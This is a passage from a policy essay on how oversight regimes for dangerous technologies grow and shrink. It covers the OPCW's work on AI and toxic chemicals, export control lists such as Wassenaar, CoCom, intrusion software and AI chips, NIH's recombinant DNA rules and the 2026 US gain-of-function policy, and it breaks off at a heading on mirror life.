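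The demonstration shows how far the schedules could fall behind. A government has no duty to declare a chemical because software predicts that it is toxic. The purpose test would cover any of these molecules if someone made it as a weapon. But a design stored on a computer is not yet a chemical, and the researchers' purpose was to warn people. Researchers doing honest work like this can give others dangerous information without breaching the convention.

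The OPCW and Morocco held a conference on AI in Rabat in October 2024. Throughout 2025, a working group of 15 experts, set up under the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, studied the subject, and in March 2026 it published a report with 16 recommendations. The group acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI and concluded that no single assessment could remain sufficient because the technology was changing so quickly.

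The working group recommended that the OPCW's staff keep an up-to-date list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification. It also called for a list of warning signs that national authorities could use to recognise misuse, and recommended that the OPCW explore using AI to map the chemicals related to known agents. The OPCW experts estimated that thousands of these chemicals might be similarly lethal but fall outside present controls.

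These recommendations do not restrict anyone's software, but they extend the OPCW's attention from poisons to a general tool that chemists also use to design medicines and materials. The reasons are sensible, and the OPCW can do little more than talk to the companies on its list. A global enforcer with the same list could require those companies to obtain licences.

### An enforcer with only a purpose test

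The founders of a global enforcer could ban developing or holding any technology for the purpose of causing a catastrophe, and permit everything else. Nobody would then have the power to classify a field of research as dangerous. The ban would cover new inventions immediately, and chemists and biologists with peaceful aims would have nothing to fear from a change in the rules.

A ban defined by purpose could work fairly well for weapons that require large stocks. An army attacking a city with nerve agents needs a large amount, along with munitions and a place to fill them. Before an attack, inspectors can infer the purpose from the quantity and the surroundings.

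The inference becomes much weaker when a small amount is enough to cause harm. A contagious pathogen multiplies, so a single vial might start a pandemic, and a laboratory developing a vaccine might have an identical vial in its freezer. Remote laboratories could further reduce the evidence. Their customers send instructions over the internet and machines carry out the experiments, so a customer may never buy chemicals or equipment. The OPCW's working group warned that traditional monitoring of such purchases may then give only a partial picture.

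To establish what someone intended, the enforcer would have to examine their messages, their searches and the people they worked with. The consultants of 1946 had proposed letting only the authority mine uranium, partly to avoid this sort of surveillance. A purpose test would leave scientists freer to choose their research, but it could greatly reduce their privacy and everyone else's.

Even with unlimited surveillance, a test of purpose would miss dangers that come from honest research. Investigating the Castle Bravo scientists' purposes would not have revealed their mistake about lithium. Bostrom's Type-0 technologies pose this kind of danger, since everyone involved acts in good faith. The test would also miss his Type-2b technologies, because each person who contributes to the damage is pursuing an ordinary gain.

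The founders could add a rule against recklessness, so that the enforcer could stop well-meaning people from taking unacceptable risks. Someone would then have to decide, before an experiment, how likely a catastrophe was and how much risk was too much. That person would hold the classification power that the purpose test was supposed to make unnecessary.

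## Export control lists: how dual-use lists grow and shrink

Governments control exports mainly through long technical lists. A customs officer can check what is in a crate more easily than what a foreign buyer means to do with it, so the lists describe goods, software and know-how by their measurable properties. A company needs a licence to send a listed item abroad, and usually gets one. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states founded in 1996, keeps the main international list of dual-use items and also lists conventional weapons. Before that, a Cold War committee called CoCom kept a similar list for more than four decades.

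A licence is a much milder restraint than an enforcer's ban, and export controls generally leave a company free to make and use a listed item at home. They still affect a lot of ordinary commerce. In 2024 EU governments authorised dual-use exports worth €77.6 billion, or 3 per cent of the goods the EU sold to the rest of the world, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

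### From proposal to law

Any member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can propose a change to its control lists. *Revising export control lists* (Evans 2014) describes a 13-section proposal form that covers, among other things, the technical case for the change, whether suppliers elsewhere already sell the item, and whether governments could control its export in practice. National experts then negotiate the wording in Vienna, often for six weeks a year, and may handle about 60 proposals. In December the plenary, an annual meeting of senior officials, approves the changes by consensus, so any state can block any change. Several states have blocked a whole year's changes to make a political point about something else.

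Defence ministries tend to propose additions, while companies whose products need a licence often suggest removals. In December 2025 the Wassenaar Arrangement's plenary rewrote entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes. It also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems, which it now considered to have "no military significance", according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

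The Wassenaar Arrangement is not a treaty, so a change to its list has legal force in a country only through that country's own law. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that Israel's law refers to the list "as periodically updated", so new entries bind immediately there. Other countries have to amend their own lists first, which can take most of a year.

Members must control every item on the group's shared list, and they may add others to their national lists. A state can add an item within days, but the group needs at least a year to change the shared list, so controls are much easier to extend than to relax. Evans describes an early example of where this can lead. The 1909 Declaration of London sorted goods into those that a navy could always seize in wartime, those it could sometimes seize, and those it could never seize. But it allowed each state to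 move goods to a stricter list on its own, and during the First World War nearly all trade became contraband.

Three other groups, which also decide by consensus, keep lists related to weapons of mass destruction. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear materials and equipment, including dual-use equipment. The Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987 by covering missiles that could carry a nuclear payload of 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and in 1993 it added missiles for chemical and biological weapons. The Australia Group's first core list consisted of only five chemical weapons precursors. A later count quoted by Evans found 63 precursors, 24 of them not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. The group also added pathogens, toxins and laboratory equipment such as fermenters and centrifuges in 1992.

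The Australia Group's members kept their list of chemicals short by concentrating on those that someone had sought or used for weapons, though they could have listed far more. This discipline is useful, but an authority meant to stop the first use of a catastrophic technology could not wait for such evidence.

The Australia Group added a catch-all rule in 2002, and the Missile Technology Control Regime did the same in 2003. Such a rule lets a government require a licence for an unlisted item if the buyer may intend it for a weapon, so a test of purpose covers gaps in the lists. The Chemical Weapons Convention also uses a purpose test, but there it is the main rule and the lists support it.

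### Long lists and broad lists

The EU merges the lists of all four groups into one. The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items* (2025) fills most of a 251-page regulation, but a longer list does not necessarily control more. Evans notes that the EU list has an entry for cameras with a particular kind of detector that responds to wavelengths between 8,000 and 14,000 nanometres, rather than one for "infrared cameras". The extra detail excludes other cameras. An entry for electronic equipment "specially designed for military use" is much shorter, but an official has to decide what it covers.

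Exporters can tell from a precise entry whether their product is covered, and the officials who grant licences have less discretion. But the entry goes out of date once engineers find another way to do the same job, so someone has to keep rewriting it. Because the lists are public, a very precise description can also serve as a blueprint. If the founders of a narrow enforcer wanted to limit its discretion with exact definitions, they would have to let it revise them often or accept that inventors could design around them.

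### CoCom's growth and the cuts of 1990 and 1991

The United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1950 to keep strategic technology from communist states. It had more power than its successor. France, for example, needed CoCom's approval to sell a listed computer to China. CoCom never published its lists.

CoCom's members disagreed about what made an item strategic. The European members generally wanted to control only technology that contributed directly and significantly to an enemy's military strength. The United States at times wanted to control anything that strengthened the Soviet economy, because the economy paid for the army. The American view prevailed around the time of the Korean War, and the controls grew into something close to an economic embargo. The Europeans won large reductions in 1954 and 1958. Both sides could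 claim to serve the same military purpose, so CoCom's scope could change enormously without anyone rewriting its mandate.

The largest cuts came as the Cold War ended. In May 1990 the White House proposed eliminating 30 of the 120 categories on CoCom's industrial list, which covered dual-use goods. It promised "higher fences around fewer goods" and wanted to change the restrictions on personal computers, which were already available worldwide. A British minister told Parliament that CoCom had agreed in June to delete 30 items (Hansard, 1990). By the following May, 80 items remained, and CoCom was about to replace them with a core list of 10 categories (Hansard, 1991).

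The fall from 80 items to 10 categories on CoCom's list exaggerates the change, because the new categories were broader. The White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater* put the 1991 reduction at 50 per cent, after a 33 per cent cut the year before. If the 50 per cent cut applied to what remained after the earlier one, CoCom removed about two-thirds of its controls in little more than a year.

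The threat had changed that year, and with it the cost of keeping the controls, while the goods were as useful to an army as before. Interviews for a National Academies report found that West Europeans no longer believed the Warsaw Pact would invade, and that many of them, especially in Germany, saw the East as a market.

Shrinking a list can also produce false negatives. The Wisconsin Project, Gary Milhollin's campaign group against the spread of nuclear weapons, complained in *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts* that almost all of the 30 categories removed from control in July 1990 could help to make nuclear weapons or long-range missiles. One category covered a type of high-performance furnace that an American company was about to ship to Iraq. Customs officers held the shipment in June, but the controls lapsed on 1 July, and the White House had to intervene to stop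 it. The furnace is a strong example, but the claim about the other categories is weaker. Tech Monitor reported that the deleted items also included diodes and transistors, and many ordinary components can help to build a missile.

### Computers that outgrew their limits

Export controls on computers caused a recurring problem because they relied on a fixed performance limit. In the 1990s the United States and its allies measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS, and required licences above a set limit. They meant the limit to cover the machines that weapons designers and codebreakers needed. But manufacturers kept making ordinary processors faster, and within a few years office computers approached a limit written for supercomputers.

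CoCom's 1991 agreement allowed Western companies to sell minicomputers, personal computers and workstations to the Soviet Union, according to Tech Monitor. From 1996, American companies could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China without a licence. By early 2002 the limit was 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times as high. Apple mocked the old limit in a 1999 advertisement boasting that the US government had classified its new desktop computer as a weapon.

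Between 1996 and 2002, governments raised the performance limit above which computer exports needed a licence, even though a computer that could help to design a warhead in 1996 could still do so in 2002. They raised it because they could no longer keep such machines from anyone, and because buyers could link many small computers together to do the work of a large one. Dropping the licences was sensible, since they no longer improved security. But wide availability would be a poor reason for a narrow global enforcer to drop its controls. If a technology really could destroy civilisation, its spread into shops and homes would make control more urgent, and the enforcer would have to control it there too.

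Encryption followed a similar course. The United States treated strong encryption software as a munition until 1996, when it moved most commercial products to its dual-use list. In 1998 the Wassenaar members lifted controls on products with keys of up to 56 bits, and on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. The 56-bit concession was modest, because earlier that year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had built a machine that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. In 2000 the members dropped the 64-bit limit for mass-market products.

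By then banks and online shops needed strong encryption, foreign companies were selling it, and programmers had published the methods. The members exempted most everyday products but kept encryption on the list, in an entry they could extend again.

### The 2013 control on intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar plenary added surveillance systems for monitoring internet traffic and tools for breaking into computers and phones to the list. European companies had sold such technology to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists. The plenary wanted to control these companies' products, but it had to describe them by what the software does.

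The entry defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software also had to either extract or alter data, or change the normal running of a program so that it carried out instructions from outside. The definition excluded debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and a few other products.

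The members controlled the systems and software that create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, such as the control panel that a spyware company sells to a police force. They did not control intrusion software itself, so a traveller with an infected phone would not need a licence. They also controlled the technology for developing intrusion software, and in export law "technology" includes technical information.

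Security researchers objected mainly to the control on technology. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser. To prove that the flaw is serious, the researcher writes a short program, called an exploit, that gets past the browser's defences and makes it run the researcher's own instructions. That program fits the definition of intrusion software. An explanation of how to write it could count as controlled technology, and the researcher might need a licence to send that explanation to the browser's maker in another country. Criminals could use the flaw while officials considered the application.

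The entry on tools caused similar trouble. Companies hire testers to attack their networks and find weaknesses, and some of the commercial tools the testers use create and deliver exploits just as spyware does. Published information was exempt, as it is across the Wassenaar list, so a researcher could publish a flaw without a licence but might need one to report it privately to the manufacturer.

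The EU put the entry into law at the end of 2014 with far less protest than the US Commerce Department met in May 2015, when it proposed a rule that would have applied the entry strictly. Google said it might need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, to continue its ordinary security work. The department withdrew the proposal, and the United States went back to the Wassenaar Arrangement to renegotiate the text.

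In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response covers sharing information needed to deal with an attack. In the entry on tools, the members used the phrase "command and control" to replace the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software, but they kept the control on tools for creating or delivering that software. They also exempted software that is limited to installing updates with the owner's permission. The United States' version of the control took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

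The exemptions introduced a purpose test. A researcher needs no licence to send an exploit to the manufacturer for repair, but may need one to sell the same exploit to a spyware company. The members had tried and failed to separate attack from defence by describing the software. They could correct the mistake partly because one powerful member had delayed applying the rule, and partly because it would have harmed some of the world's richest companies. Researchers in a small field, facing a single worldwide authority, might have had neither advantage.

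### Lists without consensus

Russia remained a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, while many other members tried to keep advanced technology from it. A Russian veto blocked several additions to the list, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary in the Stockholm research institute's yearbook. The four supplier groups still made small updates, but a growing number of states adopted the blocked controls on their own.

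According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden adopted national lists covering certain emerging technologies. Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States also adopted controls on items such as quantum computers and equipment for making advanced chips. Several governments set the same threshold for controlling quantum computers, starting at 34 working qubits (the basic units of such a machine) with a low enough error rate. They had plainly coordinated, but they did not publish the scientific reasoning behind the figure, so outside scientists had no way to check it.

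The EU then brought these national controls into its common list. In May 2025 its member states told the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control more items, according to the European Commission (2025). Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) reports that the new entries, known as the 500 series, took effect on 15 November, and that Britain scheduled similar ones for 16 December.

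The EU extended the series a year later with an update that took effect on 20 November 2026. It added equipment for making chips with extreme ultraviolet light, machines that clean silicon wafers one at a time, more types of integrated circuit and certain information-security libraries, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). The changes combined decisions that three of the supplier groups had taken in 2025 with extra commitments by EU states, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Britain planned a similar update for early December, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026).

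The veto has therefore done little to stop willing states from expanding their controls, since they can adopt a control at home after losing a vote to add it to the list. It may be a greater obstacle to shrinking the lists, because a state that loses a vote on a removal has to keep the control.

### Model weights and rented chips

The United States has also acted alone. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips and the first export control on model weights. Weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. The control covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, except weights that a developer had released for anyone to download.

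In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that the government had never enforced it. The change of government had removed a class of technology from control before anyone could learn whether the control worked.

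The same document extended other controls. Exports of advanced chips to China and other countries under US arms restrictions already needed a licence, but companies from those countries could rent such chips in data centres elsewhere. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows a foreign data centre will supply significant computing power to companies based in those countries. The data centre may need one too if it takes on such customers later. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

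Officials who close one loophole at a time can widen a control a long way without ever deciding to. The bureau called the control on data centres "a logical extension of existing controls". This is fair, because a ban on buying chips achieves little if the buyer can rent them elsewhere. But the new control extends from objects that cross a border to a service that anyone can buy online, and it requires data centres to investigate who their customers are and who owns those customers.

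### What an enforcer without rivals would lack

Rivalry explains much of the growth in these lists. The United States treated the Soviet economy as a military target, and the chip controls have a similar logic. Bargaining between rivals can also loosen a control. The Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reported that in November 2026 China announced it would extend by two months its suspension of a general ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The metals' military uses had not changed, and a Chinese trade researcher described the suspension as a sign of goodwill.

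A global enforcer would have no foreign economy to weaken and no trade talks to win, so it would lack one of the main reasons for putting harmless goods on a list. This advantage would be smaller if the enforcer feared being overthrown, because it might then see its subjects' inventions as a threat, much as CoCom saw Soviet industry.

A global enforcer would also face much less of the pressure that makes lists shrink. Companies ask for removals because foreign competitors sell the same product freely, and governments listen partly because a company can move its business to a country with looser controls. Under a worldwide ban, companies would have no foreign competitor to point to and nowhere to move. They could still lobby the enforcer, but would have to argue that the product was safe, which is much harder to show than that it is already on sale in another country.

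Technical change would still give reasons both to add entries and to remove them, since it creates new dangers and new defences against old ones. An enforcer would notice the new dangers because finding them is its job. To make it look as hard for entries it no longer needs, its founders could have every entry expire after a few years unless independent reviewers renewed it, so that the enforcer would have to keep justifying each one.

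## Recombinant DNA: a review committee that gave up its powers

American rules on genetic engineering shrank much further than the export control lists, and the agency that ran them proposed many of the cuts itself. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, classified experiments that combine genes from different species by their potential danger and prohibited some of them. By 1981 it had exempted most of this work, and in 2019 it ended its expert committee's review of individual projects. Since 2012, however, the US government has introduced and greatly broadened separate rules on research that could make pathogens more dangerous.

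### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have assembled from more than one source. In a typical early experiment, researchers put a gene from another species into a bacterium, which then copied the gene each time it divided. Some scientists working on the technique feared they might accidentally turn a harmless microbe into one that caused disease.

In 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments. It also called for an NIH advisory committee and an international conference. NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October. In February 1975, 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and recommended going ahead with most experiments under suitable precautions. The NIH committee first met the day after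 the conference, according to the NIH official Bernard Talbot in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

NIH's June 1976 guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. Physical containment ranged from P1, the standard of an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment meant using microbes that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Most researchers used K-12, a harmless strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and the higher levels required further weakened versions of it. The guidelines listed prohibited experiments separately.

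NIH presumed that an experiment was risky until evidence suggested otherwise, but it allowed most experiments to proceed with precautions. Researchers could therefore learn whether their fears were justified. If NIH had banned the whole field until someone proved it safe, it would have had much less evidence on which to relax the rules.

### Why guidelines were easier to change than regulations

Some government officials wanted to issue the rules as formal regulations, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014). NIH instead published guidelines and made compliance a condition of its grants. An institution that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to follow them in all such research, including work funded by others. Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines, but companies without federal funding could choose whether to comply.

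A regulation would have been harder to amend, because an American agency usually has to follow a formal rule-making procedure and may have to defend the result in court. A law would have been harder still. If Congress had enacted the 1976 containment levels, NIH would have needed another act of Congress to lower them. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and proposals at the time ranged from licensing laboratories to stopping the research until someone had assessed the risks. None of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

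Even so, the first major revision of the guidelines was slow. The committee began drafting it in the spring of 1977, and NIH did not issue it until December 1978, after publishing a 136-page proposal, mailing it to more than 2,500 people and holding a public hearing. But the revised guidelines included a faster procedure for later changes. Anyone could propose an amendment, and NIH had to publish it at least 30 days before a committee meeting. Members discussed the amendment in public and voted on it, and an NIH official then made the final decision. Talbot found that NIH had used this procedure to amend the guidelines about every three months.

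### The cuts of 1978 to 1982

NIH mostly used the procedure to relax the rules, though it could also have tightened them. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts had agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. The 1978 revision lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least hazardous.

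In January 1980 NIH relaxed the precautions for many experiments with K-12 and let a large share of the researchers who used it notify a local safety committee instead of NIH. In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 and a few other host organisms. In a briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, Johnson (1982) estimated that about 80 per cent of studies used K-12. The K-12 exemption therefore released as much as four-fifths of the field from NIH's control only five years after that control began.

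In April 1981 the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed going further by turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. Baltimore had signed the 1974 letter asking colleagues to postpone experiments. The committee appointed a working group, which opposed making the rules voluntary. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a simpler version that remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding and still required prior review of some experiments.

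That June the committee also declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, because its members concluded that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered such work. A committee trying to extend its authority might have added the ban anyway.

### Gene therapy and the loss of approval power

As NIH exempted more laboratory work, the committee turned to human gene transfer, in which researchers put genes into people, usually to treat disease. The first attempt had already taken place in 1980, when an American investigator ran an experiment in Italy and Israel to avoid the committee's review. The experiment failed, and the investigator was later censured for misleading foreign regulators and lost access to NIH funding. The committee's rules could not stop an experiment abroad, but a researcher who ran one to avoid review could still lose funding at home.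 Under a narrow global enforcer, researchers could not avoid review by moving an experiment to another country.

The committee prepared for gene therapy unusually early. In 1985, well before anyone submitted a plan for a human trial, one of its subcommittees drafted more than 100 scientific and ethical questions for researchers to answer. The committee approved its first trial in 1988, which was delayed because the investigators were reluctant to hand over safety data they hoped to publish.

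Gene therapy trials multiplied in the early 1990s, and many were so similar that reviewing each one in public seemed wasteful. In 1995 a panel appointed by the NIH director advised that gene transfer still deserved public scrutiny, but that the committee should review only trials that raised special concerns, such as those using a new way of carrying genes into cells. That year NIH agreed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, would take main responsibility for reviewing the trials.

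In 1996 NIH proposed abolishing the committee. NIH said that it had "continuously relinquished oversight" of parts of the field as they matured, and that the FDA could take over the rest. After public opposition, NIH kept the committee but ended its power to approve or reject trials. Researchers with NIH support still had to submit their plans, and the committee publicly discussed those that raised unusual questions.

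The death of Jesse Gelsinger, a teenager in a 1999 gene transfer trial, renewed questions about the committee's role. Investigators found failures in reporting serious side effects, sharing information between the FDA and NIH, and handling conflicts of interest. NIH responded by moving the committee's review ahead of the local ones so that local reviewers could use its advice, but the committee remained advisory. NIH also opened a public database of trials in 2004.

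In its 2014 review, the Institute of Medicine found no other kind of human research that had its own extra review body, although the risks of gene transfer resembled those of other new fields. It also found that the committee was the only body in the system that reviewed trials in public, since the FDA and the local committees met in private.

NIH tightened the criteria for public review in 2016. About 20 per cent of gene transfer trials had historically received public review, but NIH judged that only 1 per cent met the new criteria. In April 2019 it stopped accepting trial plans and renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, which advises on new biotechnologies in general and does not review individual trials.

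### Why the committee's powers shrank

Experience with K-12 accounts for most of the early cuts. Talbot wrote in 1983 that researchers in thousands of laboratories had produced millions of pieces of recombinant DNA over more than ten years, and that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. NIH also paid for experiments to measure the risks. The Collingridge dilemma is that people can most easily control a technology before they understand its effects. NIH partly escaped it by starting with strict rules that it could loosen as it learned more.

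The later cuts depended more on the FDA, which could take over the safety review of gene therapy and, unlike the committee, had legal authority over private companies. NIH could therefore give up its review without leaving the trials unregulated. In its final notice, NIH (2019) argued that researchers were sending the same plans and safety reports to both agencies, and that there was not enough evidence to treat gene transfer differently from other clinical research.

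Open meetings also helped, because scientists who thought a rule was excessive could propose a change and hear the committee discuss the evidence. But openness could also protect the committee. When NIH announced in 1996 that it wanted to abolish the committee, the public objected and NIH retreated.

Many of the people involved also had an interest in looser rules. At first, all the committee's members were scientists. After 1978 at least six of its 25 voting members had to come from fields such as law, public health or the environment, but scientists remained influential. The 1981 exemption for K-12 began with a letter from the local safety committees of institutions that did the research. NIH existed to fund science, and the rules delayed the work it was paying for.

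These scientists could be self-interested and still right about the risks. A presidential commission on bioethics reported in 1982 that it had not found gene splicing to be the Pandora's box that some people feared. But NIH's position helps explain why it was so willing to give up control, since it would still have its main job if it abolished every rule on recombinant DNA. An enforcer that existed only to stop dangerous technologies would have less and less to do as it cleared them, and no other agency would take over the cases it dropped.

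### The case against ending public review

NIH received 43 comments on its August 2018 proposal to end the reviews. Only a minority of commenters wanted to keep the whole system as it was, but several objected to losing a public forum. One pointed out that the committee's members might have chosen to review more trials than NIH had sent them since 2016. This is a fair criticism of the 1 per cent figure, which counts only the trials that met NIH's new criteria and could leave out others that raised difficult questions.

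Hammond (2020) made a broader case in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, written for the Third World Network, a campaign group. Local committees now made the final decision on nearly all genetic engineering experiments, and they consisted mainly of professors from the institution whose work they reviewed. They rarely met in public, and a member who thought an experiment too risky could no longer appeal to a national body. Gelsinger's father had asked NIH to keep the committee's role in gene therapy, without success.

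Hammond also objected that NIH was policing scientists it funded. In more than 40 years, NIH had never used its strongest penalty, ending an institution's funding for recombinant DNA research, even though some local committees had failed to meet for years. The researcher who went abroad in 1980 did lose NIH funding, so individuals faced more risk of punishment than universities did.

NIH replied that local committees had always reviewed every gene transfer trial, including the large majority that never had a public review. That answers the worry that nobody would check safety, but not the complaint about secrecy. Hammond cited a count of 128 containment breaches involving recombinant DNA that institutions reported to NIH between 2004 and 2017. The count shows that the remaining risks were not purely theoretical, though it doesn't measure how much harm the breaches did.

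### New rules for dangerous pathogens

While NIH was giving up its reviews of gene therapy, the US government was adding controls on pathogen research. In the 1970s, NIH had examined the risk that researchers might accidentally make K-12, a harmless bacterium, dangerous. But some pathogen researchers deliberately gave disease-causing organisms new abilities in order to study them, so evidence that K-12 was safe could not show whether these experiments were safe.

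A 2012 policy covered dual-use research on a short list of agents and types of experiment, and a 2014 policy made research institutions responsible for overseeing it too. In 2017 the government added guidance on reviewing projects that might create or enhance a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Hammond complained that only government officials could sit on the review group, and that even their names were secret. In 2024 a single policy combined the two kinds of oversight.

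On 5 May 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order suspending federal funding for work that might be "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning research that makes a biological agent more dangerous by enhancing its properties. The order also called for a new policy to replace the 2024 one. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), published that June, explained to researchers how the agency would end or suspend projects.

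The White House approved the new policy on 20 July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the change, which drops the government's list of agents, as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and for any life sciences research in countries of concern or by foreign institutions or individuals of concern. Officials from several departments will keep a list of these countries, institutions and individuals.

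### How the 2026 policy defines "dangerous"

Research must meet three conditions to count as dangerous gain-of-function research. It must involve a biological agent. It must aim to produce one of seven outcomes, produce one, or carry a substantial risk of doing so. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences".

The seven outcomes cover making an agent more harmful, weakening immunity or vaccines against it, helping it resist treatment or avoid detection, and making it more stable or easier to spread. They also cover changing which hosts or tissues it can infect, making a population more susceptible to it, and recreating an extinct or eradicated agent. A footnote adds mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules.

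The definition of a biological agent includes any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food, water, equipment or other materials, so even bread mould would qualify. The policy also widened the executive order's definition. NIH's *Implementation Update* of May 2025 quoted a clause on making a human population more susceptible to an agent, and the 2026 version of the clause adds animals and plants.

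The condition about consequences is therefore the main limit on the ban, but its threshold is far lower than the one Bostrom set for devastation. The U.S. Government's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade restrictions on an important agricultural commodity. It also says that the consequences could include an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. The government has good reasons not to fund an experiment that might have any of these consequences, but a world authority with this definition would control far more than existential risks.

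Researchers whose work might meet the definition can still receive funding if a new national review body finds that the work does not meet it. The body will include officials and experts in fields such as microbiology, ethics and law enforcement, and should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. It may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers state that their work is not dangerous. The policy does not set out an appeal process for researchers whose projects the body rejects.

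A researcher who unexpectedly finds that a project may be dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such a project can lose their federal life sciences funding for up to five years, as can their institutions. Nobody faces a similar penalty for abandoning a harmless experiment. Cautious researchers and universities will therefore tend to stop and report harmless projects, even if the review body is fair.

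### What the government stopped

*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reported that the US government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads fairly slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd main target for a policy meant to prevent catastrophic outbreaks. Some of the suspended projects concerned antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen.

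The suspensions last until agencies publish detailed guidance and set up the review system. The policy gave agencies 120 days, ending in mid-November 2026, to issue the guidance, and gave research institutions until mid-January 2027 to create their own review committees. A temporary halt can therefore last well over a year while officials decide what the permanent rule covers.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the federal health agency for emergency preparedness, promises a "single, clear standard" in place of several subjective ones. Many scientists doubt that the standard is clear. According to 虎嗅网, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long supported stricter oversight, thought the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University,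 feared it would discourage infectious disease research in general.

The American Society for Microbiology warned that stopping several broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society represents many of the scientists who stand to lose funding, but its concern is reasonable, since researchers often have to study how a pathogen evades a treatment to find a better one. The policy accounts for this by allowing the development of essential medical products and requiring reviewers to weigh the benefits, but it lets them decide how much those benefits count.

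The ban covers only federal funding. The U.S. Government concedes that it would need new legislation to stop all such research by American organisations, and a group of officials is considering how to manage privately funded work. For now, institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must check all their life sciences research and report any privately funded projects that meet the definition. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves an entity of concern, but officials will monitor how AI and biology develop together.

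### Replacing the 1976 guidelines

NIH is also preparing to replace the guidelines that came out of Asilomar. In August 2026 its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a policy covering all biomedical laboratory research with biohazards, whether or not it uses genetic engineering. This would extend the rules to toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that can transmit disease), and natural pathogens that cause human disease.

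The draft would loosen other rules. It would no longer cover genetically modified plants, and it would let one member of a local committee approve certain low-risk experiments on the committee's behalf, which the present guidelines forbid. According to an NIH comparison (2026), institutions would no longer have to report minor accidents to NIH, but they would have to post all their accident reports on a public website.

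## Mirror life: judging a technology before it exists

NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA after scientists had run thousands of experiments without demonstrating any harm. Nobody has comparable evidence about mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms, because no mirror organism exists. Some of the scientists who once hoped to make one now want governments to forbid it because they fear that the first could do irreversible damage.

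### Collingridge's dilemma

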